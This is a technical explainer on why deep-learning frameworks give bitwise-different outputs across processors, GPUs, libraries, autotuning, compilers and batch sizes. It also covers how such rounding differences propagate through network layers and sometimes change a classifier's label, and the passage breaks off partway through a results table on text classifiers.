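Programmers who call a convolution or matrix product in PyTorch or TensorFlow usually let the backend choose the kernel. The choice depends on the processor, the installed libraries, the matrix sizes and sometimes a speed test that the software runs at start-up. The values in the matrices seem to have little effect on the choice. Schlögl and colleagues ran one convolution layer with twelve combinations of real and random inputs and weights on a set of two-core machines, and for each combination, the same machines had outputs that matched one another.

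### Vector instructions and processor cores

Schlögl and colleagues ran TensorFlow 2.5.0 and three trained convolutional networks in the same software container on 75 machines, 64 without a GPU and 11 with one. They rented most of the machines from Google and Amazon. The networks had between 59,354 and 24.7 million parameters, and each classified three images. The 64 machines without a GPU produced only three different outputs for the smallest network, but up to 16 for the larger ones.

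The researchers trace most of the CPU differences to vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. A 256-bit instruction handles eight fp32 numbers and a 512-bit instruction handles sixteen. A kernel that keeps one running sum per position therefore groups the terms of a dot product differently on different processors. On two-core machines, an 18-layer network gave five outputs, which matched the available instructions:

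| Processor generation | Instructions | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Sandy Bridge, Ivy Bridge | no AVX2 | A |
| Intel Haswell, Broadwell | AVX2 (256-bit) | B |
| Intel Skylake, Cascade Lake | AVX-512 (512-bit) | C |
| Intel Ice Lake | AVX-512 with extensions | D |
| AMD Rome, Milan | AVX2 and AMD's own extensions | E |

This is a correlation, and processors gain many features at once. The supplement by Schlögl and colleagues shows that fused multiply-add arrived together with AVX2, so either could explain the change from output A to output B. The AMD machines also didn't always produce a separate output, since they matched Haswell and Broadwell on the smallest network.

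The number of cores matters too, because the software divides a convolution among them and then combines the pieces. For the 18-layer network, Skylake machines with 2, 4, 8 and 16 cores gave four different outputs. But different processor generations agreed more often when they had more cores, and the number of different outputs in the table fell from five to three at 16 cores. Schlögl and colleagues explain that each core's share of the work becomes too small for the widest vector instructions, so the newer Intel processors compute in the same way.

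### GPU generations and libraries

Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, give a small example of what a change of GPU can do. They fill a 100 × 100 matrix $M$ with the value 0.01 and compute

$$\operatorname{tr}(M^TM) = \sum_{i,j} M_{ij}^2 = 10{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 1.$$

An NVIDIA A100 returns 0.99999994, one fp32 step below 1, and an H100 returns 0.99999905, sixteen steps below. Since fp32 cannot store 0.01 exactly, the A100's result is the closest fp32 number to the exact answer for the stored matrix. The software selects a different matrix kernel for each GPU, and the two kernels group the terms differently.

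One reason to select different kernels is that GPUs have different numbers of cores (NVIDIA calls them streaming multiprocessors). A kernel may split long sums into several parts to keep all the cores busy. Cooper and colleagues used a common rule to choose the number of parts for one matrix product from a language model. The rule gave 2 parts on an A100 with 108 cores, 8 on an L40S with 142 and 16 on an H100 with 114. They also tried 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts on six matrix shapes, and for every shape the five choices gave five different results.

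NVIDIA guarantees that the routines in cuBLAS, its standard linear-algebra library, return the same bits on every run within one version of the CUDA toolkit, on GPUs with the same architecture and number of cores. A new version may change the results. A user quotes this guarantee in a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*. For another set of linear-algebra routines, NVIDIA warns that the number of threads and the spacing of a matrix in memory can also change the bits.

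Even two A100s may give different results. Möller and colleagues compared a full A100 with a virtual slice of one and found identical results for one image classifier but not for others. The differences may arise because the slice has fewer cores available.

Intel's *Numerical Reproducibility* warns that, on CPUs, a routine in the company's oneMKL library may return slightly different results when a program calls it again with the same inputs. The library has modes that prevent this under certain conditions. Schlögl and colleagues saw no such variation on CPUs, but their TensorFlow setup used a different library, Eigen.

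### Automatic tuning

Some of the GPU outputs in the survey varied between sessions because of autotuning, in which a library times different algorithms and uses the fastest. Libraries do this because the fastest convolution algorithm on a given GPU is hard to predict. In PyTorch, autotuning is optional for convolutions. The library runs the timing test for each new set of sizes, then uses the fastest algorithm for those sizes until the process ends. Because timings are noisy, the next test may select a different algorithm, even on the same machine.

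Schlögl and colleagues recorded which algorithm TensorFlow chose for each layer of their 18-layer network. A GTX 1650 and an RTX 2070 used the same algorithm for the first 15 convolutions. Their outputs differed because the RTX 2070 computed the last three as matrix products, while the GTX 1650 used Winograd's method.

The choice could also change on a single GPU. TensorFlow timed each candidate algorithm only once, on random data, just before the first image, so a brief delay in memory access could change which one it chose. In 33 sessions with the same network and image, TensorFlow ran six sequences of algorithms on a P100 and produced four different outputs. Some sequences gave the same output because all the methods based on matrix products gave bit-for-bit identical results. The same GPU could also run other sequences in a different host machine.

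These experiments covered only convolutional networks and one version of TensorFlow. Cooper and colleagues tested autotuning on the matrix products of language models. They ran the same search on an A100, an L40S and an H100, with 72 candidate configurations for the small batches used in text generation. The search selected the same configuration on all three GPUs for only three of nine matrix shapes, and repeating it on the A100 changed the selection for one of the nine.

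Most of these choices, however, did not affect the result. The 72 configurations produced only four distinct outputs, because the block sizes changed the speed but not the order of addition. The output depended mainly on the number of stretches in each sum. With ordinary fp32 arithmetic, the configurations selected for the three GPUs gave identical bits for seven of the nine shapes. When the search could also select TF32, which is faster, it did so in 26 of 27 cases, and no shape then gave the same bits on all three GPUs.

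Pazienza (2026), in *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, measured how autotuning affects AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and the molecules bound to them. For each input and random seed, the model generates five candidate structures and ranks them by a confidence score. AlphaFold 3 uses XLA, a compiler that translates a model into a program for a particular chip. On GPUs, XLA can autotune by timing kernels while it compiles. OpenXLA, the project that maintains XLA, warns that compiling the same model twice can therefore produce programs with slightly different results.

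Pazienza compiled AlphaFold 3 twice on an NVIDIA L4 GPU and compared 300 predictions. Only 35 of the 1,500 candidate structures were identical, and the top-ranked candidate changed in 7.3% of predictions. With autotuning off, all 300 predictions were identical. Recompiling never changed a result on two generations of TPU, Google's machine learning chip. The practical effect was usually small. When the top candidate changed on the L4, the bound molecule typically moved by 0.18 ångströms, less than the width of an atom.

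### Compilers and precision settings

A compiler can change the precision of intermediate results as well as the reduction order. It often fuses neighbouring operators into one kernel, so an intermediate result can stay in fp32 instead of being written to memory in bf16. In RMSNorm, fusion can remove the extra rounding before the weight is applied. That rounding changed the result by one bf16 step in the earlier example.

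The compiled program also depends on the chip. Pazienza compiled AlphaFold 3 for two TPU generations, v5e and v6e, with the same version of XLA, and the resulting programs differed. The top-ranked candidate changed in 18.0% of predictions. Pazienza did not establish which difference between the programs was responsible.

A program may not even use the precision that its code appears to request. If AlphaFold 3 asks for an fp32 matrix product without specifying how to compute it, the default precision is 8 significant bits on a TPU, 11 on a GPU and 24 on a CPU. Pazienza tested how much this contributed to the disagreement between the v6e and the L4:

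| Main part of the network | fp32 matrix products | Predictions with a different top candidate |
|---|---|---|
| bf16 | default precision | 20.7% |
| bf16 | highest precision | 20.7% |
| fp32 | default precision | 20.0% |
| fp32 | highest precision | 0.3% |

Neither change helped on its own, because each left a large part of the computation at low precision.

Some settings do not affect every kernel. Cooper and colleagues switched TF32 off in PyTorch, but kernels written in Triton still used it because Triton has a separate setting for each matrix product. Their largest error was $7.6 \times 10^{-4}$ of the output's scale, compared with $4.8 \times 10^{-6}$ for true fp32 arithmetic.

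### The number of GPUs

Large models often run on several GPUs. If the software divides a dot product among them, each GPU adds up its own share and the system combines the partial sums. A sum of 4,096 terms becomes two partial sums of 2,048 terms on two GPUs, or four partial sums of 1,024 terms on four GPUs. If the software instead gives each GPU different columns of the output, one GPU computes each dot product in full, but the library may select a different kernel for the smaller matrices.

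NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility* and AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* both warn that changing the number of GPUs can change the results of training. According to AMD, dividing the work differently among the same GPUs can also change them.

### Batch size

The Thinking Machines post explains why kernels often lack batch invariance. The numbers below come from Cooper and colleagues, who searched for the fastest configurations for one layer of an eight-billion-parameter language model on an H100 with 114 cores. Each entry in the layer's output is a sum of 14,336 products.

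1. The kernel divides the output matrix into tiles and assigns them to cores. Normally, one core computes all the sums in its tile from start to finish.
2. With 2,048 rows, the output has 2,048 × 4,096 entries. Tiles of 128 × 256 entries give 256 tiles, enough to occupy every core.
3. With 32 rows, tiles of 32 × 128 entries give only 32 tiles, so 82 cores would have nothing to do.
4. To use the idle cores, the kernel splits every sum into eight stretches of 1,792 products. This gives 256 pieces of work.
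5. The kernel adds the eight partial sums together. The reduction order is now different from the order for 2,048 rows, and the rounding errors may be too.

In the earlier example from Thinking Machines, each entry is a sum of 4,096 products whose absolute values average about 500,000 and add up to about 2 billion. The largest difference, 1,669.25, is less than a millionth of that total, or about 14 times the unit roundoff of fp32. But the exact entries are at most about 1.7 million in size, so the difference is at least about 0.1% of the entry it affects.

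The effect does not depend on such unusual inputs. Cooper and colleagues used cuBLAS to compute fp32 products of random inputs at twelve batch sizes from 1 to 64, for six shapes on each of three GPUs. For every shape and GPU, the first row of the output differed from the output for that row computed alone at eleven of the twelve batch sizes.

Besides splitting the sum, a library may choose a smaller tensor-core instruction for a small batch, which can add numbers in a different order internally. For a single row, the fastest kernels often do not use tensor cores. Normalizations have the same problem as matrix products when there are fewer rows than cores.

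The result of attention can even depend on how the serving software divides up a single request. The software caches earlier tokens, and some kernels process cached and new tokens separately. Thinking Machines give the example of a kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens. If 80 tokens are cached and 48 are new, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If all 128 tokens are new, it needs only four blocks, so it groups the terms of the sum differently.

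A row's position in the batch usually does not affect its result if the batch size stays the same. *CoRun* (2026) calls this position invariance and finds it in most standard kernels that process tokens independently. An exception is stream-K, which balances the load by splitting the sums differently in different tiles.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that many servers regroup requests as they generate tokens, so one answer from a public server may pass through batches of several sizes. They add that batch composition can also affect mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialized parts of the network. If a load limit sends a token to a different part, the difference is structural, because the token passes through different weights.

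### The dispute over thread order

Horace He, who wrote the Thinking Machines post, attributes varying answers under greedy decoding to server load, which changes the batch size. Another common explanation is that GPU threads finish in an unpredictable order. This affects a sum if the kernel uses atomic adds, which let many cores add to the same total as they finish. According to He, a language model normally uses no atomic adds when it computes its logits. There are usually enough rows for each core to handle whole sums, and a kernel that splits a sum can combine the parts in a fixed order with little loss of speed.

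Neither explanation covers autotuning. The three causes can be told apart by repeating a computation under different conditions:

| Cause | Same process, same batch | After a restart or recompilation | With another batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic adds | can change | can change | can change |
| Autotuning | stays the same | can change | can change |
| Batch-dependent kernels | stays the same | stays the same | can change |

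Thread order can change the results of kernels that use atomic adds. Cooper and colleagues ran a split matrix product with atomic adds 50 times for each of six shapes on three GPUs. In 15 of the 18 combinations of shape and GPU, all 50 results differed. When they added the parts in a fixed order, every run gave the same result, and the kernel was typically 4% faster, so there is little reason to use atomic adds for these products. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) describes atomic adds as uncommon when modern language models generate text.

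Other models rely more on atomic adds. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility* (2024) reports that nondeterministic GPU kernels changed the outputs of a graph neural network, a model that combines information from linked items (here, scientific publications that cite one another). The variation was larger in training but also occurred when a trained model made predictions. Training a language model can also involve atomic adds, because a common attention kernel uses them to compute gradients.

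Thread order cannot explain the AlphaFold 3 results, because the predictions were identical when Pazienza saved a compiled program and ran it again, although this check covered only ten inputs with one seed each. Batch size cannot explain the results either, since every prediction ran in its own process with the same settings. Schlögl and colleagues also ruled out thread order in their experiments, because the outputs stopped varying once they accounted for the choice of algorithm.

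For language-model servers, the evidence favours Horace He's explanation. When Thinking Machines switched to slower, batch-invariant kernels, a model produced the same output every time for a repeated prompt. This test alone does not rule out autotuning as the cause, because the new kernels also had fixed configurations. But once a server has finished tuning, its kernel configurations stay fixed, so autotuning cannot explain why its outputs still vary with load.

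Autotuning could still make two servers give different outputs, or make one server's outputs change after a restart. To guard against this, NVIDIA's Megatron Core library has a deterministic mode that reuses saved tuning choices or picks a configuration by a fixed rule. AMD tells users to disable autotuning if they need bitwise identical training runs. Horace He's statement that a server always gives the same output for the same set of requests therefore holds as long as the server keeps the same kernels, but a restart with autotuning may change the kernels.

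## How small differences grow or shrink through a chain of layers

Two backends usually differ in more than one operator. A language model applies hundreds of operators before it produces a logit, and each one passes on existing differences and adds its own rounding errors. The size of the final difference depends on how strongly each layer responds to a small change in its input.

### A recursion for the difference

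Suppose that backends A and B run the same network on the same input. Let $f_l$ be the exact function of layer $l$, and let $\alpha_l$ and $\beta_l$ be the rounding errors that the two backends make inside that layer:

$$a_l = f_l(a_{l-1}) + \alpha_l, \qquad b_l = f_l(b_{l-1}) + \beta_l.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$a_l - b_l = \big(f_l(a_{l-1}) - f_l(b_{l-1})\big) + (\alpha_l - \beta_l).$$

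The first bracket is the old difference after it has passed through the layer, and the second is the new rounding difference. The layer's gain $g_l$ is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two nearby inputs. If $e_l$ is the size of the difference after layer $l$ and $r_l$ is the size of the new rounding difference, then

$$e_l \le g_l\, e_{l-1} + r_l.$$

Both backends start from the same input, so $e_0 = 0$. The first layer gives $e_1 \le r_1$, the second $e_2 \le g_2 r_1 + r_2$, and the third $e_3 \le g_3 g_2 r_1 + g_3 r_2 + r_3$. After $L$ layers,

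$$e_L \le \sum_{l=1}^{L} r_l \prod_{k=l+1}^{L} g_k.$$

Each layer adds a rounding difference, which is multiplied by the gains of all the layers after it. The table shows the results for a rounding difference of 0.001 in every layer.

| Gain of every layer | Bound after 30 layers | Bound after 60 layers | Factor on the first layer's error (30 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0096 | 0.0100 | 0.047 |
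| 1.0 | 0.030 | 0.060 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.164 | 3.03 | 15.9 |

With a gain of 0.9, the bound never exceeds 0.01 at any depth, and the last ten of the 30 layers contribute about two thirds of it. With a gain of 1.1, the first ten layers contribute about two thirds of the bound.

### Why the bound is usually too high

*LAMP* (2026) notes that worst-case rounding bounds for deep networks grow exponentially with depth. Actual errors usually grow much more slowly, partly because a layer's gain measures amplification in its most sensitive direction, and rounding errors seldom lie close to that direction. For example, a large $n \times n$ matrix of independent random entries with mean zero and variance $1/n$ roughly preserves the length of a typical vector but doubles the length of a vector in its most sensitive direction. In a chain of 30 such matrices, the gains multiply to $2^{30}$, about a billion,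 but a typical error would keep roughly its original length.

Errors from different layers also partly cancel. If they are independent with mean zero, their squares add up instead of their sizes:

$$e_L \approx \sqrt{\sum_{l=1}^{L} \Big(r_l \prod_{k=l+1}^{L} g_k\Big)^2}.$$

For the 30 layers in the table, this gives about 0.0023, 0.0055 and 0.038 instead of 0.0096, 0.030 and 0.164. As in a dot product, this estimate fails if the errors have a common direction.

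A third reason is that a bound may treat all entries of a layer's output as if they were equally inaccurate. El Arar, Filip and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*, therefore follow the relative error of each entry separately. They consider layers that multiply the previous output $h$ by a weight matrix and apply an activation function $\phi$, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If $v_i = \sum_j w_{ij} h_j$, the sensitivity of entry $i$ is

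$$\kappa_i = \left|\frac{v_i\,\phi'(v_i)}{\phi(v_i)}\right| \cdot \frac{\sum_j |w_{ij} h_j|}{\left|\sum_j w_{ij} h_j\right|}.$$

The second factor is the cancellation ratio from the error bound for dot products. To first order, the largest relative error after layer $l$ is at most

$$\varepsilon_l = \max_i\, \kappa_i\,(\varepsilon^W_i + \varepsilon_{l-1}) + \varepsilon^\phi,$$

where $\varepsilon^W_i$ comes from rounding in the dot product and $\varepsilon^\phi$ from rounding in the activation. This is the same recursion with relative errors. The cancellation ratio is never below 1, so a matrix product cannot reduce this bound, but an activation can.

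Even this recursion passes the worst relative error of one layer on to every entry of the next. Suppose a layer outputs 1 and 0.001, and only the second value has an error, of 10%. If the next layer adds the two, its result changes by 0.0001, or about 0.01%, while the recursion allows for a change of 10%.

Because the sensitivities vary so much between entries, El Arar and colleagues use them to choose a precision for each dot product. Their algorithm computes a layer in fp8, estimates $\kappa_i$ from the result, and recomputes only the sensitive entries in fp16. It treats the numerator of the cancellation ratio as a constant, because the numerator varied much less than the denominator in the networks they examined. They tested small, fully connected networks of three, five and eight layers on images of digits and clothing. Mary (2025) reports in slides on this work that networks with ReLU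 could match the accuracy of fp16 with more than 80% of the dot products in fp8. Most of the harmful error in these networks therefore came from a minority of entries.

### Which operators damp and which amplify

An operator's gain depends on its input as well as its formula. Chen tested this with noisefloat, a tool that runs three copies of a computation, randomly rounds each one up or down, and estimates how many decimal digits the copies share. The table gives the lowest number of shared digits in each output, using a simulated format close to fp32.

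| Operator | Easy case | Digits | Hard case | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | matrix that preserves lengths | 4.3 | subtracts two numbers near $10^8$ | 0 |
| Convolution | averages neighbouring values | 6.2 | subtracts neighbours near $10^8$ | 0 |
| Layer normalization | row with ordinary variance | 3.7 | nearly constant row | 0 |
| Attention | scores of 2 and −2 | 6.3 | scores $2^{-29}$ apart | 0 |
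| Sum | 256 positive numbers | 6.0 | 256 pairs near $\pm 10^8$ | 0.4 |

Chen designed the hard cases to fail, so they do not indicate how often trained networks lose digits. In the linear case, the two inputs differ by 1, 2 or 4, but fp32 numbers near $10^8$ are 8 apart, so rounding the inputs to fp32 loses their exact difference before the subtraction.

**Activations.** ReLU has a slope of 0 or 1, so it never enlarges an absolute difference, and it removes the difference completely when both versions are negative. In an image classifier that Chen trained, ReLU outputs shared about 10 digits on average, more than any other activation's. This is above the 7.2 digits of fp32, probably because the tool gives its maximum score when all copies are identical, as when ReLU returns zero. Saturating functions flatten out for large inputs and shrink differences there. The slope of tanh is 1 at zero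 but only about 0.01 at 3, so a difference of 0.01 near 3 shrinks to about 0.0001. GELU can enlarge differences slightly, since its slope reaches about 1.13.

**Residual connections.** Many deep networks add the output of a block to its input, $y = x + F(x)$, so an existing difference passes through unchanged and the block adds its response to that difference. If $F$ has a gain of 0.1, the whole step has a gain of at most 1.1, and an early difference can grow by a factor of at most about 17 over 30 blocks. If each block's response is perpendicular to the incoming difference, the difference grows by a factor of only $\sqrt{1 + 0.1^2} \approx 1.005$ per block, or about 16% over 30 blocks. Rounding can also erase a small contribution from a block. For example, adding 0.0016 to 1.0 in bf16 gives 1.0.

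**Normalization.** Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a row and divides by $\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance. When the variance is tiny, the division enlarges every difference. Chen's nearly constant row has entries of about 1 with a standard deviation of $2^{-22}$, and $\epsilon$ is $10^{-12}$, so the division multiplies differences by about 970,000. An fp32 rounding error of $6 \times 10^{-8}$ in an entry becomes 0.06, a quarter of the standard deviation of the normalized row. A larger $\epsilon$ reduces this effect because the factor cannot exceed $1/\sqrt\epsilon$, which is about 316 for $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$.

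Normalization also reduced numerical accuracy somewhat on ordinary data. In another of Chen's classifiers, the hidden values shared 6.45 to 7.05 digits on average before normalization and 5.84 to 6.30 afterwards. Batch normalization, which uses the mean and variance of a batch, lost the most digits. RMSNorm kept the most, which Chen attributes to it not subtracting a mean and so avoiding the cancellation.

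**Softmax and attention.** *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) bounds the error in attention stage by stage, using the fact that softmax's output changes by at most half as much as its input. If two tokens have equal scores, raising one score by 0.01 changes their weights from 0.5 each to about 0.5025 and 0.4975. If one token already has 99% of the weight, the same change moves the weights by only about 0.0001.

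The scores themselves can have large errors, though. An absolute error in a score becomes a relative error of about the same size in its exponential. Rounding a score near 20 to bf16 can change it by up to 0.0625, which changes the ratio between two attention weights by up to about 6%. Chen's test of softmax on scores near 1,000 shows the same effect in simulated fp32. Adjacent fp32 values are about $6 \times 10^{-5}$ apart at that size, and the softmax outputs shared only 3.5 digits.

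A change in the attention weights has little effect on the output if the value vectors are similar. In Chen's hard case, the two weights were almost equal and the value vectors opposed each other, so the weighted vectors nearly cancelled and left a small output. A small absolute error was then enough to leave the output with no correct digits.

**Recurrent steps.** A recurrent network applies the same layer once for every element of a sequence, so the chain is as long as the sequence. A gain of 1.01 per step multiplies an early difference by about 21,000 over 1,000 steps, while a gain of 0.99 reduces it to about 0.00004 of its original size. A saturating activation or a gate that discards old information can keep the gain below 1. (A language model that reads back its own output adds another loop, but there a difference must first change a token.)

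### Steps where the output jumps

Some operators have no finite gain because their output jumps when the input crosses a boundary. Most small changes in the input don't cross one and leave the output unchanged.

Rounding to a lower-precision format is the most common example. The fp32 values 1.00390 and 1.00391 lie on either side of a bf16 rounding boundary. They differ by 0.00001, but bf16 rounds them to 1.0 and 1.0078125, which makes the difference 781 times larger. If both values were on the same side of the boundary, they would round to the same number and the difference would disappear.

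When two values that differ by $d$ are rounded to a grid with a much larger spacing $s$, the chance that a rounding boundary falls between them is about $d/s$. If one does, the rounded values differ by $s$; otherwise they are equal. The average absolute difference is therefore still $d$, but it is concentrated in a few large jumps, and the root mean square rises from $d$ to $\sqrt{ds}$. For $d = 10^{-6}$ and the bf16 spacing just above 1, about one value in 7,800 jumps, and the root mean square becomes 88 times larger. With 4,096 such values per row, there is about one jump every two rows. The next matrix product can then spread the jump to every entry of its output.

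Max pooling replaces a small patch of an image with its largest value, and some networks also store that value's position for later use. If two values are almost tied, rounding barely changes the maximum but can change its position. In *Fuzzy PyTorch*, Gonzalez-Pepe, Akhaddar and colleagues (2026) observed this in FastSurfer, a network that labels regions in brain scans. They ran it repeatedly on CPUs with random rounding in most floating-point operations. The internal values for the background outside the brain varied substantially, which they traced to unstable max-pooling positions. The final segmentations still overlapped almost perfectly, with a lowest score of nearly 0.9985 out of 1, because a later step masks the background.

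Top-k selection keeps the $k$ highest-scoring items and discards the rest. A small difference in the scores changes the selection only if the items ranked $k$ and $k+1$ are nearly tied. If they swap ranks, one replaces the other in the output.

Mixture-of-experts models use top-k selection to route each token. A router scores the experts, which are separate blocks of weights, and the layer computes a weighted average of the outputs of the best $k$:

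$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} p_i\,E_i(x).$$

Suppose $k = 2$ and the three highest scores are 2.000, 1.001 and 1.000. After a softmax over the two selected scores, the first expert has a weight of 0.73 and the second 0.27. If rounding reverses the order of the second and third scores, a different expert supplies 27% of the output. Unlike the effect of the load limits mentioned earlier, this can happen even when there are no other requests in the batch.

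Higher precision makes such a swap of experts less likely, but doesn't reduce its effect when it happens. Deeper models have more layers where a swap can occur. If each of 60 layers independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing a token's experts, about 6% of tokens would change experts at least once.

### Measurements of growth with depth

Transformers do not appear to amplify rounding errors exponentially under ordinary conditions. *TTrace* (2025), which presents a tool for finding errors in distributed training software, proves that a newly initialized transformer layer of width $d$ has, with high probability, a gain of at most $1 + O(d^{-1/2})$. If the constant in the $O$ term were 1, a layer of width 4,096 would have a gain of at most about 1.016, and 128 layers could enlarge an early difference up to about sevenfold. Under further assumptions, the expected relative difference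 grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers.

Researchers changed the input of a GPT model by about one bf16 rounding error and compared the layer outputs with those of an unchanged run, for up to 128 layers. The relative difference rose gradually and stayed within a small multiple of bf16's precision. Correctly splitting the model across several GPUs produced differences of the same order. Llama and Mamba models showed similar patterns, and fp8 training did not cause exponential growth either. Differences could also shrink. A bug in the first layer caused an error about 100 times bf16's precision, which was large in the first few layers but faded in later ones.

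The theorem does not cover trained weights, which can have larger gains. Gonzalez-Pepe and colleagues measured a trained fp32 classifier that uses the WavLM transformer to detect Parkinson's disease from speech. Under random rounding, its class probabilities agreed to about four digits, compared with the 7.2 that fp32 can hold. That corresponds to a relative error more than a thousand times the unit roundoff. Part of this error comes from long sums inside the operators, which matter less in a bf16 model that accumulates in fp32. The classifier's accuracy and similar metrics were as stable as in runs without random rounding, because choosing the class with the largest probability hid the variation.

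### Where the error enters

Möller and colleagues measured the individual terms of the unrolled sum. They ran an image classifier on an A100 up to layer $i$, copied the intermediate result to an H100, and ran the remaining layers there. They recorded the difference between the logits of two classes for every $i$. Moving the switch from layer $i-1$ to layer $i$ changes only the hardware for layer $i$, so the resulting change in the logits is that layer's rounding difference after the later layers have amplified or damped it.

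In a vision transformer, most of the shift between the two GPUs came from the first layer, the model's only convolution, which turns image patches into vectors. In the two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and EfficientNetV2-S, many layers made small contributions in both directions, and Möller and colleagues compare the trace to a random walk. The pattern also depended on the pair of GPUs. For some pairs, the vision transformer's first layer made no measurable contribution, but small differences from its linear and attention layers were still enough to change the label.

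The researchers had altered these models so that one chosen image lay almost exactly between two labels. The traces therefore show where hardware differences enter and how they add up, but not how often those differences change a label in an ordinary model.

An error near the end of a language model can do more harm than one in the middle. *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026) simulated low-precision arithmetic in a small GPT-2 model, rounding up or down at random. It compared rounding errors in the output head, the matrix product that computes the logits, with those in an earlier feed-forward block. The random part of the feed-forward errors added 0.083 nats to the model's loss, about one fiftieth of what errors in the output head added. Later layers changed the direction of the feed-forward errors, so those errors had much less effect on the predicted probabilities.

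*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared bf16 with fp16 and found that the output head was also the main point of amplification there. Whether the two formats chose the same token at a given step depended mainly on the margin, and the error that had built up over the 22 layers of a TinyLlama model did not predict where they would differ. Recomputing the output head in fp32 when the margin was very small made the generated texts agree more often, but when fp32 was extended to earlier layers as well, agreement fell from 63% to 44%. Higher precision brings a layer's output closer to the exact result for its own input, but the inputs from the earlier bf16 and fp16 layers still differ, so the final results need not come closer together.

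A large local error can also disappear before the output. Chen inserted unstable operators into small image classifiers and checked whether three randomly rounded copies of the computation chose the same label. Normalizing nearly constant rows could lose almost all the correct digits, but the copies still agreed on the label because its score led the others by a large enough margin. The label was more likely to change when nearly tied attention weights were combined with large opposing values.

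### The TensorFlow and CNTK comparison

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2019) reported an early example of divergence in *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment*. They trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, in TensorFlow and used a conversion tool to transfer it to CNTK, Microsoft's deep learning framework, with the same weights. Accuracy fell from 82.66% to 74.35%. For images that the two versions labeled differently, the researchers compared the versions' outputs layer by layer. The table shows some of the values for one image.

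| Value | TensorFlow | CNTK |
|---|---|---|
| An entry after the first activation | 2.50329142 | 2.50329163 |
| Another entry after the first activation | 3.72458271 | 3.72458232 |
| Final score for label 0 | 5.757 | 1.921 |
| Final score for label 8 | 4.199 | 4.967 |

After the first activation, the values agreed to about seven digits, as expected from fp32 rounding. By the last layer, TensorFlow's highest score was for label 0 and CNTK's was for label 8. Guo and colleagues concluded that differences in computation can grow in deep models until they cause wrong predictions.

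Rounding is an unlikely explanation for a gap this large. The difference grew from about $4 \times 10^{-7}$ to 3.8, a factor of roughly ten million, which would require an average gain of about 2.3 in each of the 19 remaining layers. If ordinary small differences grew this fast, changing an image by one brightness level out of 255 could shift the final scores by tens of thousands, and the network could hardly classify photographs. Labels would also change far more often between machines than Schlögl and colleagues observed.

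In the same study, Guo and colleagues moved ResNet-20 from a PC to a web browser. The outputs of the first convolution again agreed to about seven digits, but the final scores were very different, and accuracy fell to 77.08% in each of Chrome, Firefox and Safari. The cause, confirmed by the developers of TensorFlow.js, was a bug in how that library handled 1 × 1 convolutions. All three browsers used TensorFlow.js to run the model.

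The researchers did not isolate the cause of the CNTK gap, but a fault or a structural difference, such as another padding convention, would explain the numbers better than rounding. If the fault or difference first affected a layer after the first activation, the earlier values would still agree to seven digits. Every later layer would receive altered inputs, so its output would differ even if it computed correctly.

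## When a difference changes a classifier's decision

Most rounding differences do not change a classifier's label because the same logit remains the largest. The size of the difference needed to change the label depends on the margin between the two largest logits.

### The margin condition

Suppose that backend A computes the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for an input and backend B computes $z'_1, \dots, z'_K$. Let $w$ be the label that A chooses, with the margin

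$$g = z_w - \max_{j \ne w} z_j.$$

If no logit differs by more than $d$ between the backends, and $g > 2d$, then B chooses the same label. To prove this, take any other label $j$. In B, the logit for $w$ is at least $z_w - d$ and the logit for $j$ is at most $z_j + d$. Therefore

$$z'_w - z'_j \ge (z_w - d) - (z_j + d) = (z_w - z_j) - 2d \ge g - 2d > 0,$$

so $w$ still has the highest logit. The factor of 2 covers the worst case, in which the top logit falls by $d$ and its closest rival rises by $d$.

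For example, the logits 2.31 and 2.29 have a margin of 0.02.

- If no logit moves by more than 0.008, the worst case is 2.302 against 2.298. The label cannot change.
- If the logits can move by 0.015, the worst case is 2.295 against 2.305, and the label changes. But if both logits rise by 0.015, they become 2.325 and 2.305, and the label stays the same.

Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the label nor the softmax probabilities. Kasa and colleagues therefore give a sharper version of the condition, which replaces $2d$ with the largest change in any logit minus the smallest, counting decreases as negative.

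They also prove a version for probabilities. It measures the change with the total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac12 \sum_i |p_i - p'_i|,$$

which is at least as large as the change in any single probability. The label cannot change if the gap between the two highest probabilities is more than 2 TV.

If either version of the condition holds, the label cannot change, but a label can also stay the same when both fail. In one experiment by Kasa and colleagues, changing the batch size in bf16 changed 375 labels. All 375 predictions failed the probability condition, as the guarantee requires, but about 44% of the predictions that failed it kept their labels.

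The margin condition also gives a rough idea of how often rounding changes labels. Suppose that 1% of inputs have margins below 0.1, spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. If the logits differ by at most $10^{-5}$, only inputs with margins up to $2 \times 10^{-5}$ are at risk, which is about two in a million. If the logits can differ by 0.01, about two in a thousand are at risk. These figures apply to ordinary inputs, since an attacker can deliberately push an input towards a tie.

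### Text classifiers in different serving contexts

Kasa and colleagues trained 180 text classifiers, one for each combination of four designs, three sizes, five datasets and three random seeds. Two designs used the architecture of BERT, which reads a whole text at once, and two used that of GPT-2. The tasks included judging the sentiment of film reviews and sorting news by topic. The researchers ran the models in 3,960 serving contexts, usually changing one setting at a time while keeping the trained weights and the text fixed. Since repeated runs were bitwise identical, any difference had to come from the changed setting.

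The results below exclude 22 models that did little better than guessing, because a model can be perfectly stable but useless if it gives every text the same label.

| What changed | Average share of labels changed | Highest share in one comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Padded width | 10.3% | 67.1% |
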